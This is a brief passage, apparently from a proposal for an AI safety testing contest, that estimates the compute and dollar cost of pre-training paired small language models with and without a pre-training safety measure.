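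The closest thing to a controlled test is a pair of small models that the tester pre-trains from scratch, one with the safety measure and one without. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens needs 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. An H200 running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 83 hours and cost roughly $500. Three pairs, or six models, would cost about $3,000.

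A model that small has few dangerous abilities to remove. A model with eight times as many parameters, trained on eight times as much text, would need 64 times as much computing. That would cost about $32,000 a model, which is still affordable for testing one or two measures. Leading models cost far more to pre-train, so no lab is likely to build a second one without its safeguards just for a contest. For those models, Track 2 could show the final failure rate and the effect of any later measures, but not the effect of the pre-training measure.
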